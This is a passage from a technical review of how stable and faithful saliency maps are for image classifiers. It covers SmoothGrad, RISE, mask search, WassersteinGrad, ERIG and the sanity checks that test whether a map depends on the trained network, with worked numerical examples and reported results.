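Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, report even less agreement, but with a stricter measure. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced a given map. If it could only guess, with an accuracy of 50%, the consistency was 1, and if it was always right, the consistency was 0. For two networks that read handwritten digits, it was right 97.3% of the time, which gives a consistency of

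1 − 2 × (0.973 − 0.5) = 0.054

Maps made with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had an average consistency of 0.07 for a convolutional network on digits and 0.33 for a network that detects lung fluid on chest X-rays. With integrated gradients, the averages were 0 and 0.17. Support vector machines, classifiers whose training has a single best solution, reached 0.94 with SHAP.

A consistency of 0 means that the maps are perfectly distinguishable, but they can still have features in common. If one network's maps always had a faint mark in the corner, the classifier could identify them by it every time, even if the rest of the map was identical. The gap between neural networks and support vector machines is more informative than the individual figures.

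Watson and colleagues argue that the maps change because of the networks rather than the attribution methods. They compared the layers of retrained digit networks and found that the final layers were similar but the middle layers were not. This is consistent with the networks computing the same answers in different ways, in which case faithful maps should differ too.

Retraining only part of a network appears to change the maps less. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, predicted how authentic people would find 1,367 AI-generated images. They kept six pretrained networks fixed and trained a small prediction module on top of each one ten times. Maps from the same pretrained network were mostly stable, but maps from different networks usually agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally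 well. The stability is less impressive because all ten versions of a network shared the same visual features.

Coarser summaries can also be steadier. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks regions of the image instead of single pixels and correlates the rankings of different models. With ResNet50 and InceptionV3, these correlations stayed largely stable across seeds.

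### Why learned masks change

A learned mask can change because of the settings used to find it, which have nothing to do with steep slopes. Bansal and colleagues ran Fong and Vedaldi's mask search on the same photographs and varied one setting at a time: the random seed, the number of steps (10, 150 or 450 instead of 300) and the blur radius (5 or 30 instead of 10). The masks for ordinary networks were highly sensitive to these settings, and a larger blur radius produced more scattered masks. Masks for the robust networks were much more stable.

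One cause is that the mask search is non-convex, so it can end at any of several local optima. A different seed changes the starting mask, which can lead the search to a different optimum. With too few steps, the search may not reach an optimum.

Another cause would remain even if the search always found the best mask. In the earlier two-patch example, keeping either patch was equally good. Now suppose that one is slightly better: the score is 0.80 with only the left patch visible, 0.81 with only the right patch, and 0.81 with both. With a penalty of 0.3 per visible patch, the preservation losses are:

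| Mask | Original image | Left patch slightly brighter |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 0.3 − 0.80 = −0.50 | 0.3 − 0.82 = −0.52 |
| Keep right | 0.3 − 0.81 = −0.51 | 0.3 − 0.81 = −0.51 |
| Keep both | 0.6 − 0.81 = −0.21 | 0.6 − 0.82 = −0.22 |

Brightening the left patch raises its score by 0.02, which is enough to move the best mask from the right side of the image to the left. The score is smooth and the optimiser is working correctly. The mask jumps because it shows only the highest-scoring patch, and the two patches have nearly equal scores.

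*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes these two problems in general terms. Estimation error is variation between seeds, datasets and settings, and standard statistical methods can handle it. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the system equally well, so a better estimate of one does not rule out the others.

For masks, the final losses help tell these problems apart. If two runs with the same settings end with different masks and clearly different losses, at least one search has failed. If the losses are practically equal, the photograph probably has several good answers, and choosing one would be arbitrary. Such photographs are not rare, since the beam search in the previous section found more than one small sufficient combination of patches in about 30% of the photographs tested.

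Comparing two occlusion masks tests their stability only if both runs minimise the same loss. Changing the penalties or the blur radius changes the loss, so a mask that changes with them is not necessarily unstable.

### Is the noise in the gradient or in the network?

Gradient maps of ordinary networks often look like scattered speckles. Smilkov and colleagues considered whether these maps might be accurate, with the scattered pixels really central to how the network decides, or whether the derivatives might fluctuate in ways that mean very little, making the gradient a poor measure of importance. They favoured the second explanation, but called it a conjecture.

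A gradient map can be speckled and still be stable. A linear classifier with irregular weights, for example, has a speckled map that is the same for every image. Speckle that stays in place when the image changes slightly is a lasting property of the network, so only speckle that moves is evidence that the gradient fluctuates.

Even a fluctuating gradient is correct for small enough changes. The table shows what the slope of the ripple function at x = 0 predicts for steps of various sizes.

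| Step | Change predicted by the slope | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0094 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.0046 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.095 |

The prediction is excellent for the smallest step but more than ten times too large for the biggest. Researchers can make the same comparison on a real network by changing the image a little in the direction of the gradient and checking whether the score changes as predicted. If the prediction fails even for steps of one brightness level, the map describes only changes too small for an ordinary digital image to contain. I think much of the dispute is therefore about scale. Someone studying a network's weakness to tiny changes needs the raw gradient, but finding which parts of a dog the network uses requires a measure that holds over larger changes.

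Robust training provides some of the best evidence that gradient maps do reflect the network. Bansal and colleagues found that plain gradients of robust networks showed visible structures, such as the outline of a goblet, without any smoothing. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found that adversarial training made the maps sparser and more concentrated on contours. (They mainly used SmoothGrad, but plain gradients led them to the same conclusion.)

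Zhang and Zhu repainted photographs in other styles to check whether the networks relied more on shape. Repainting destroys most of the texture but keeps the overall shape. The results below are for Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly before the repainting.

| Network | Accuracy on original photographs | Accuracy after repainting |
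|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.3% | 16.8% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 69.0% | 9.8% |
| Weak adversarial training | 79.1% | 22.1% |
| Strong adversarial training | 66.4% | 19.8% |

The adversarially trained networks coped better with the loss of texture, as expected from their maps. The network whose training was stopped early did not, so lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the advantage. The advantage was modest on Caltech-256, but on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of smaller photographs, strong adversarial training raised accuracy on the repainted images from 7.3% to 18.8%.

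This evidence suggests that cleaner maps can come from a real change in the network, but it doesn't show that every speckle in an ordinary network's map matters. Robustness also lowers accuracy. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the robust ResNet-50 classified 56.3% of ImageNet validation photographs correctly, compared with 75.6% for the ordinary one.

Smoother activation functions can also give cleaner maps. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus only while computing the map, and found that a β of about 1 worked well. This requires no retraining, but the map is then computed from a slightly different network than the one that made the prediction.

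Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, instead trained networks with softplus from the start. They argue that speckle mostly reflects real, sharp changes in the function the network learned. They measured speckle by the map's expected frequency, an average that is low for smooth maps and high for speckled ones. In networks that differed only in their activation function, this frequency rose on average as softplus approached ReLU. This held for three image collections, one of them at two sizes, with ten seeds each.

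They then measured how far other methods depart from the plain gradient using the "explanation gap", which is the difference between the expected frequency of a method's map and that of the plain gradient map. The table shows expected frequency and explanation gap for networks trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, with all values multiplied by 10,000.

| Map | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus: expected frequency | Softplus: gap |
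|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM simplify the ReLU network's maps but move them away from the plain gradient. The softplus network largely avoids this trade-off because its plain gradient map is already simpler than either of the ReLU network's smoothed maps. Among networks trained on the full ImageNet, a vision transformer also had little to smooth away. SmoothGrad lowered its expected frequency only from 0.222 to 0.221, compared with 0.263 to 0.247 for ResNet-50.

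The gap is a narrow measure of faithfulness, however. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so the measure assumes that the plain gradient is faithful, which is disputed. The measure also ignores where the highlights are. Flipping a gradient map from left to right would leave its expected frequency unchanged, so the gap would still be zero even though the map would highlight the wrong side of the photograph.

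## Averaging over repeated runs

When a map depends on tiny details of the image, a random seed or a starting mask, an obvious remedy is to make many maps and average them. The meaning of the average depends on what varies between the runs.

| What varies between runs | Variation the average reduces | What the average describes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the image | Jumps in the gradient between nearby images | One network, around one photograph |
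| Random masks over the image | Dependence on one choice of hidden pixels | One network, on partly hidden versions of one photograph |
| Start of a mask search | Dependence on the starting mask | One network, but the average may be a bad mask |
| Training seed | Differences between retrained networks | A group of networks |

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of one image. Smilkov and colleagues add random Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, compute the gradient at the noisy copy, repeat this n times with fresh noise, and take the mean:

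(1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + ε_i), for i = 1 to n

They tested it mainly on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. A σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values best balanced the sharpness of the map against keeping the structure of the photograph, though the ideal level varied between images. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies.

Smilkov and colleagues judged both settings by eye because they had no correct maps to compare with. In 200 random photographs, SmoothGrad consistently looked more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients, especially when the object had a uniform background. This makes the maps more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. Smilkov and colleagues also did not establish why the method works. One possibility is that noise might affect some textures more than others.

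Training a network on noisy images also cleaned up its saliency maps, and combining this with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps. But noisy training produces a different network, so it can't explain one already in use, as SmoothGrad can.

### What the average estimates

Let f_σ(x) be the expected score of a noisy copy of x:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

This is a blurred version of the score function, because its value at x is a weighted average of the scores around x. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, describe the same operation as a convolution. Since the noise does not depend on x, we can differentiate inside the average:

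∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of the blurred score. The blur averages the score over nearby images, so it does not mix the values of neighbouring pixels in the heatmap.

The ripple function from the previous section, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), has a slope of 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies a wave of frequency k by e^(−k²σ²/2). For k = 1000 and σ = 0.003, which is less than one brightness level, this factor is e^(−4.5), or about 0.011. The expected slope is then 1 + 0.11 cos(1000x), which ranges from 0.89 to 1.11.

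The identity holds only if the slopes keep their signs. The table compares the ripple with a second pixel whose slope is always 5. The averages are expected values for σ = 0.003.

| | Ripple at x = 0 | Constant slope |
|---|---|---|
| Plain slope | 11 | 5 |
| Average slope | 1.1 | 5 |
| Average absolute slope | 6.4 | 5 |
| Average squared slope | 51 | 25 |

The signed average ranks the steady pixel higher, while the absolute and squared averages rank the ripple higher. The average absolute slope measures how steep the score typically is, even when rises and falls cancel in the signed average. The average squared slope equals the square of the average slope plus the variance, so nearly all of the 51 here comes from fluctuation. Averaging the signed slopes first and then taking absolute values gives an unsigned heatmap of the blurred score's sensitivity.

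Averaging squared gradients can still rank pixels well. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah and colleagues measured an ImageNet deletion score of 0.157 for squared SmoothGrad and 0.179 for the signed version, where lower is better. Removing a pixel with a steep but fluctuating slope can have a large effect, even if small increases in the pixel's value have no consistent effect.

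The main finding can also depend on the signs of the saliency values. Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, adapted SmoothGrad to a network that outlines lesions in brain scans. They used 50 noisy copies and a σ of 0.05, on intensities scaled to a standard deviation of 1, which is far less noise than Smilkov and colleagues recommend. In one of the two types of scan, the maps were positive inside a lesion and negative around it, which suggests that the network responded to the contrast between them. The surroundings also mattered in a separate test, where the network did not detect lesions that the researchers had placed on a black background and needed about 7 mm of tissue around a lesion's border to segment it.

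### Sampling error

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) distinguishes the average over a finite set of copies from the expected value that it estimates. For the ripple, the gap between the two can be large. The expected slope is close to 1 at σ = 0.003, but the slope at a single noisy copy still has a standard deviation of about 7. The standard error of an average over n copies is

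7.1 / √n

which is about 1 for 50 copies and 0.1 for 5,000. With 50 copies, the standard error is as large as the slope itself, and the average has the wrong sign about one time in six. Increasing σ does not help, because it removes the remaining ripple from the expected slope but the individual slopes vary as much as before.

Judging by eye how many copies to average may be unreliable, because going from 50 to 100 copies reduces the standard error by only 29%, which would be hard to see on a heatmap even if the error were still large. A better check is to compute each pixel's standard error, which is the standard deviation of its derivative over the copies divided by √n, where n is the number of copies.

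Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, use Hoeffding's inequality to give a sufficient number of copies m:

m = (range)² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

The range is the difference between the largest and smallest possible values, t is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. The ripple has a range of 20, so the formula gives 738 copies for an error of at most 1 with 95% probability, although a normal approximation gives about 190. If each of the 150,528 derivatives in a colour photograph had the same range, about 3,100 copies would keep all of them within that error at once.

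The range is hard to find for a real network. Binder and colleagues bound gradients by multiplying the sizes of the weights in every layer, so the bound can become very large. They compare gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and divides it among each neuron's inputs. In the version of LRP that counts only positive contributions (β = 0), every value is between 0 and 1, whatever the weights.

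For a range of 1, 185 copies are enough to keep the error below 0.1 with 95% probability, by the formula. But that limit is useless for most LRP values. They add up to 1 over the whole image, so their average in a photograph of 150,528 numbers is less than 0.00001.

For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues also compared two averages made from separate sets of copies. With Gaussian noise, 50 copies per average and ResNet-50, the median distance between the two averages was 546 times as large for squared gradients as for LRP with β = 0. After they scaled every average to the same length, the ratio fell to 2.6. For a version of LRP that also counts negative contributions (β = 1), it fell from 84.5 to 1.1. Most of LRP's apparent advantage therefore came from differences in scale between the methods.

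They also think LRP's maps change little when researchers randomise a network's weights because LRP is insensitive to the size of the weights. This insensitivity makes the averages settle quickly, but it may be a disadvantage in a map that is supposed to depend on what the network has learned.

### Replacing the samples with a formula

Some methods avoid sampling error by approximating the average directly. *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SmoothDiff, which replaces the derivatives of the nonlinear functions that cause the jumps with their expected values. SmoothDiff is more than 100 times as fast as SmoothGrad.

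*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) softens the ReLUs on the backward pass only. If noise makes a ReLU's input vary around z with a standard deviation of s, the ReLU is on with probability Φ(z/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The softened ReLU passes on that fraction of the gradient. At z = −0.5s it passes on 31% instead of none, and at z = 0.5s it passes on 69% instead of all of it.

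This is exact for one ReLU under normally distributed noise, but multiplying the percentages across layers assumes that the ReLUs switch independently. If two ReLUs in a row always switch together and are on 50% of the time, the path through them is open 50% of the time, but multiplying their percentages gives 25%. The approximation replaces sampling error with an error that more computing time cannot reduce.

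The results are still encouraging. Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced ordinary gradients with their version in four procedures, including SmoothGrad, and tested each on three networks using five measures. The average result improved in 46 of the 60 comparisons.

### Bias and the choice of noise

The smoothed gradient can differ from the original gradient, even when it is estimated perfectly. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that nothing guarantees that the smoothed gradient represents the original faithfully. For example, a single ReLU has a slope of 0 at x = −0.1. With σ = 0.1, 16% of the noisy copies are above zero, where the slope is 1, so the smoothed slope is 0.16. Averaging more copies brings the estimate closer to 0.16 rather than to the original slope of 0.

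Whether this bias matters depends on the size of the changes under study. For the ripple at x = 0, smoothing reduces the slope from 11 to 1.1. The smoothed slope is wrong for tiny steps but close to the function's average slope over steps of 0.1.

Noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. If black is 0 and σ is 0.1, a black pixel falls below 0 in half the copies and a pixel of value 0.05 does so in 31%, but a mid-grey pixel almost never does. In *AdaptGrad*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) connect such out-of-range samples with extra noise that SmoothGrad adds to the map, and propose adapting the sampling to reduce that noise.

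The choice of σ also determines which features of the score appear in the map. Differentiation amplifies fast waves, while noise damps them. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the combination a band-pass filter because it suppresses both very slow and very fast waves. For one pixel, the combined factor, k · e^(−k²σ²/2), is largest at k = 1/σ. With σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, one cycle of the wave at which the factor is strongest spans about 63% of the pixel's range.

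As a result, changing σ can change the order of the pixels. Take the score

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 0.005 sin(1000x₁) + 0.03 sin(100x₂) + x₃

at (0, 0, 0). The expected slopes are:

| Noise σ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 0.68 | 2.94 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 1 |

Each pixel ranks highest at one of the three noise levels. All three maps are correct, but each shows the effect of a different size of change.

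Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that such contradictions can also occur with squared gradients. Their analysis relies on a formula in which noise suppresses fast waves in squared gradients too, but this does not happen with the ripple function, whose average squared slope is about 51 at both σ = 0.003 and σ = 0.03. Squared averages can still change their order with σ, because with more noise the average includes steeper or flatter parts of the score further away.

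A user who tries several noise levels may be tempted to keep the map that looks right. Mehrpanah and colleagues offer two ways to avoid this choice. One picks the noise level σ whose filter best matches the frequencies in the network's score. The other, SpectralLens, averages the squared gradients over all noise levels from 0 to 1. Both give more consistent results, but their deletion scores on ImageNet, where lower is better, were 0.187 and 0.169, compared with 0.157 for squared SmoothGrad at the usual 10% noise level.

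A simpler precaution is to show the map at several noise levels and state which regions stay bright at all of them. Sarpong and Commey include the distribution of the perturbations among the assumptions a study should report.

### RISE

RISE, the random-mask method by Petsiuk and colleagues, needs only the network's output, not its gradients. The importance of pixel i is the expected score over all random masks M that keep it:

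E[f(x ⊙ M) | M_i = 1]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying image and mask pixel by pixel, so hidden pixels become zero. The program estimates this expected score from N random masks:

1/(p · N) · Σ f(x ⊙ M_j) · M_ji, for j = 1 to N

where p is the probability of keeping a pixel and M_ji is the value of mask j at pixel i. In other words, RISE adds up the masks, weighting each by the score of the image it leaves visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) confirms that the two formulas agree for on/off masks.

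Petsiuk and colleagues drew each mask on a 7 by 7 grid, keeping each cell with probability 0.5. They enlarged the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph and shifted it by a random number of pixels. Masking pixels independently could confuse the network the way an adversarial example does, and would need many more masks. They used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

The two-patch examples show what the numbers mean. Suppose a third patch has no effect on the score. With on/off masks and p = 0.5, the expected values are:

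| Score | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Irrelevant patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An irrelevant patch gets the average score of all the masked images, not zero. Rescaling each row from its lowest to its highest value gives the same heatmap whether either patch alone is enough or both are required, even though the raw values differ.

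RISE also has sampling error. In the first row, the value of the irrelevant patch has a standard error of about 0.015 with 4,000 masks. Part of this error comes from chance variation in the number of masks that keep the patch. Dividing by the actual number instead of the expected number would reduce the error to about 0.010. This error is small compared with the 0.25 gap between the patches, but a small object in a photograph may raise the average score by much less than 0.25.

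Petsiuk and colleagues show failures in which RISE found the important features but left noise in the background, which they attribute partly to the limited number of masks. Over three independent runs, the average insertion score for ResNet-50 was 0.7267, with a standard deviation of only 0.0006. Individual maps may still be unstable, because their errors largely cancel when scores are averaged over a whole collection of photographs.

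Averaging over more masks reduces the sampling error but does not change what the map measures. Each mask hides about half the photograph, so the map shows which regions help the network recognise an object in half-hidden photographs.

### When the highlighted region moves

Pixel-by-pixel averaging works best when noise changes the brightness of a highlighted region but not its position. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) computed how a neural weather model covering France used high-altitude winds to predict rainfall around Paris. When they added noise to the wind data, the highlighted region also moved.

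At noise levels below 0.4, the forecast error increased by less than 1%, but the centre of the gradient map moved by 10 to 15 km on average, or four to six grid cells. For forecasts five hours ahead, in which the model repeatedly uses its own output as input, the shift reached about 115 km.

One cause is max pooling, in which a layer passes on only the largest value in each small window, so the gradient flows back only to that value's position. If noise makes a neighbouring value the largest, the gradient moves there. The researchers argue that noise can similarly redirect the attention layers of a transformer.

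Averaging blurs such maps. Their method, WassersteinGrad, instead computes a barycentre. It treats each map as a heap of sand with the same total weight and looks for the heap that takes the least work to rearrange into all the others, where the cost grows with the square of the distance. For two maps of five cells, this gives:

| | Values |
|---|---|
| First noisy copy | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Second noisy copy | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
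| Average | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 |
| Barycentre | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |

The practical version of WassersteinGrad adds a little blur to make the calculation faster. Essafouri and colleagues tested it on 100 cases of heavy rain, using 20 noisy copies of each. For forecasts one hour ahead, the spatial pattern of its map changed about 21 times less under small perturbations than SmoothGrad's. Computing the map took 1.96 times as long. On a faithfulness test for forecasts five hours ahead, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.016, so there was no clear gain in faithfulness.

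The barycentre makes sense if both copies show the same feature in slightly different places. But if the bright cells fall on the two wheels of a bicycle, the barycentre lies between them, where neither map showed anything. The method also loses the signs because it takes absolute values first, although a variant restores them by multiplying the barycentre by the original gradient. The tests covered only one weather model, so the size of the shifts in ordinary image classifiers is still unknown.

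### Stabilising integrated gradients

Entropy-regularised integrated gradients, or ERIG, aims for a stable map without repeating the run. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, follow the line from the baseline image to the photograph, as in integrated gradients. At each step, they divide the change in the score among the pixels using the weights

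w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ)

where g_i is the gradient at pixel i. The weights add up to 1, so the attributions still add up to the difference in score between photograph and baseline. A low temperature τ gives nearly all the weight to the pixels with the steepest gradients, and a high τ divides it almost equally. A τ of about 3 worked well for several networks.

The table shows their results for ResNet101 on ImageNet. IDGI, an earlier method, uses weights proportional to g_i². SmoothGrad used 50 copies and 10% noise. Overlap measures how well the map matches the outline of the object. The last two columns give the largest absolute and relative changes in the map under 50 small random perturbations.

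| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Overlap (higher is better) | Largest change (lower is better) | Relative change (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.078 | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.129 | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.162 | 0.00009 | 1.07 |

Across eleven networks and two image collections, ERIG improved stability about 47-fold and localisation by about 24% on average over the next-best method. On ImageNet, it led by only 0.44% on measures based on pixel rankings.

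The stability figure needs careful reading, because a uniform map would also barely change. Suppose three pixels have gradients of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With τ = 3, their ERIG weights are 0.329, 0.333 and 0.338. If a small perturbation changes the gradients to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the weights become 0.338, 0.333 and 0.329. No weight changes by more than 0.01, but the order of the pixels reverses, and a rescaled heatmap would look very different. Dividing the change by the overall size of the map, as in the last column, does not solve this, because most of that size comes from the value that all pixels share.

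Real maps still contain useful differences between pixels, as the overlap results show. Comparing the pixel rankings before and after the perturbation would show how much of the 47-fold gain remains visible on a heatmap. Myana and colleagues warn that low noise and high stability do not guarantee a faithful or well-placed map.

The weights also give a share of the score to pixels that don't affect the network's output, because exp(0) = 1. Integrated gradients would give those pixels zero.

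### Averaging masks and networks

Averaging two good masks can produce a bad one. In the two-patch example with the score max(m₁, m₂), the preservation masks (1, 0) and (0, 1) both keep the score at 1. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), lowers it to 0.5. With the earlier penalty of λ = 0.3, each original mask has a loss of −0.7, while the average has a loss of −0.2.

The average shows how often the search kept each patch, which depends on where the searches started. If two patches are interchangeable but 80% of the starting masks favour the first, the average is (0.8, 0.2), and the first patch seems four times as important. Restarts are more useful for finding the mask with the lowest loss.

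Gradient maps of retrained networks are easier to average because the gradient of an average score is the average of the gradients. The averaged map is therefore exactly the gradient map of an ensemble whose score is the mean of the individual scores. RISE and integrated gradients have the same property. If the ensemble makes the predictions, the averaged map is the right one to use.

A gradient averaged over retrained networks can misrepresent every network in it. If one network computes x₁ and another computes x₂, the averaged gradient is (0.5, 0.5), although neither network uses both inputs. A hospital that uses only one of these networks needs the map for that network. The average shows which pixels this kind of training tends to make important.

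NoiseGrad, which Essafouri and colleagues mention as an extension of SmoothGrad, adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad adds noise to both. Their averaged maps describe many slightly altered versions of the trained network, so a user has to check that these versions still make similar predictions.

### Showing the spread

A pixel that scores 0.5 in every run has the same average as one that scores 0 in half the runs and 1 in the others. A map of the standard deviation, shown next to the average, distinguishes the two. For SmoothGrad, the user should also report the noise level σ, the number of noisy copies and the standard error. Comparing the averages of two separate halves of the copies, as Binder and colleagues did, is a quick way to check whether there were enough copies. VarGrad uses the variance of the noisy gradient maps as an attribution map, but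 it is safer to treat high variance as a warning that the maps disagree in ways the average doesn't show.

For masks, even the average and standard deviation of each patch together don't show which patches the search keeps together. Suppose half the runs return (1, 0) and half return (0, 1), so the search always keeps exactly one patch. If half the runs instead return (1, 1) and half return (0, 0), the search keeps both patches or neither. The average and standard deviation of each patch are 0.5 in both cases.

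To tell these cases apart, the user has to compare whole masks, for example by grouping those that overlap strongly. A useful report shows one mask from each group, with its loss and the share of runs that ended in that group. The loss measures how good the mask is, while the share mainly reflects how easily the search finds it.

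## Testing whether the map depends on the trained network

Averaging can make a map clean and stable, but a method that ignores the network can also produce such a map. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, produces the same clean outline of a bird every time without using a classifier. If an attribution method works in a similar way, its maps will look sensible even for a network that is faulty or has learned nothing.

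Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed destroying what the network has learned and checking whether the map changes. In their example, someone assigns diagnoses to medical scans at random and retrains the network. If the map stays the same, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

### Two ways to destroy what a network has learned

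The first test randomises the weights:

1. Make the map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make the map again for the same image.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to see which layers each method depends on.

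In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network of the same design until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. They compared its maps of test images with those of a network trained on the true labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the weight test on Inception v3, in 17 stages, and on smaller networks for MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothes. It ran the label test only on the smaller networks. It compared maps by rank correlation, structural similarity, and a measure based on the directions of edges. It computed the rank correlation twice, once with signed attributions and once with their absolute values.

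| Method | After randomising weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected patches |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Looked similar, but the signs were scrambled | Signs changed, but the object's shape remained |
| Guided backpropagation | Stayed the same | Changed somewhat, but still highlighted the digit |

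Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map of gradient-weighted activations by the guided backpropagation map, also stayed the same under weight randomisation. SmoothGrad's map changed substantially in the label test. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts SmoothGrad as passing the weight test but notes that its map became a noisy edge drawing rather than pure noise.

Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps had changed least under randomisation, also produced the maps that most resembled the output of an edge detector. They warn of confirmation bias, because a viewer who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the network classified the image as a bird easily assumes that the outline is the reason for the classification.

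Edges in a map do not prove that the method ignores the network, though. Adebayo and colleagues showed that even the ordinary gradient can mark edges in a very simple convolutional network, which slides one small filter over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. Take a row of six pixels and a filter that computes −2 times one pixel plus the next:

| | Values |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
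| Filter outputs | −0.2, −0.2, 0.4, −0.8, −0.8 |
| After ReLU | 0, 0, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| Gradient at each pixel | 0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0 |

The filter is active only where it straddles the edge, so only the two pixels beside the edge have a nonzero gradient. The gradient is correct even though the filter was not trained to find edges, because this network's score depends on the edge.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

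Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only in how it passes signals back through a ReLU. The gradient blocks the signal if the ReLU was off in the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus's DeconvNet, an earlier visualisation method, instead blocks negative signals. Guided backpropagation does both:

| ReLU's input | Signal from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
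| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that this small change makes the method reconstruct the image. As an extreme example, suppose a network applies four filters to two pixels: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter feeds two ReLUs, one that adds its output to the score and one that subtracts it. These always cancel, so the score is 0 for every image, and the ordinary gradient is correctly 0 too.

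Guided backpropagation drops the ReLUs that subtract, because the backward signal reaching them is negative. For the image (1, 0), the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active and add up to (2, 0). For the image (0, 1), the result is (0, 2). In both cases the map is a copy of the image at double brightness, even though the network's output never changes.

A large random network behaves similarly. Each active filter points partly in the direction of the image patch it is applied to. If the active filters' contributions all count as positive, this shared part adds up and the rest averages out. Nie and colleagues proved that with enough random filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image for any class, while the ordinary gradient returns noise.

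This works with a realistic number of filters only if the filters are small. About a thousand filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where every unit takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 filters did in a convolutional network.

Guided backpropagation reconstructs only part of the image when the network is trained. The first layer of a trained network typically responds to edges, so smooth patches drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more. The guided map of a cat from a trained VGG-16 left out some of the background, while a VGG-16 with random weights reproduced the photograph in every detail. Guided backpropagation therefore depends somewhat on the trained weights, mainly those of the convolutional layers. When Nie and colleagues kept those weights and randomised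 only the final, fully connected layers, the map hardly changed.

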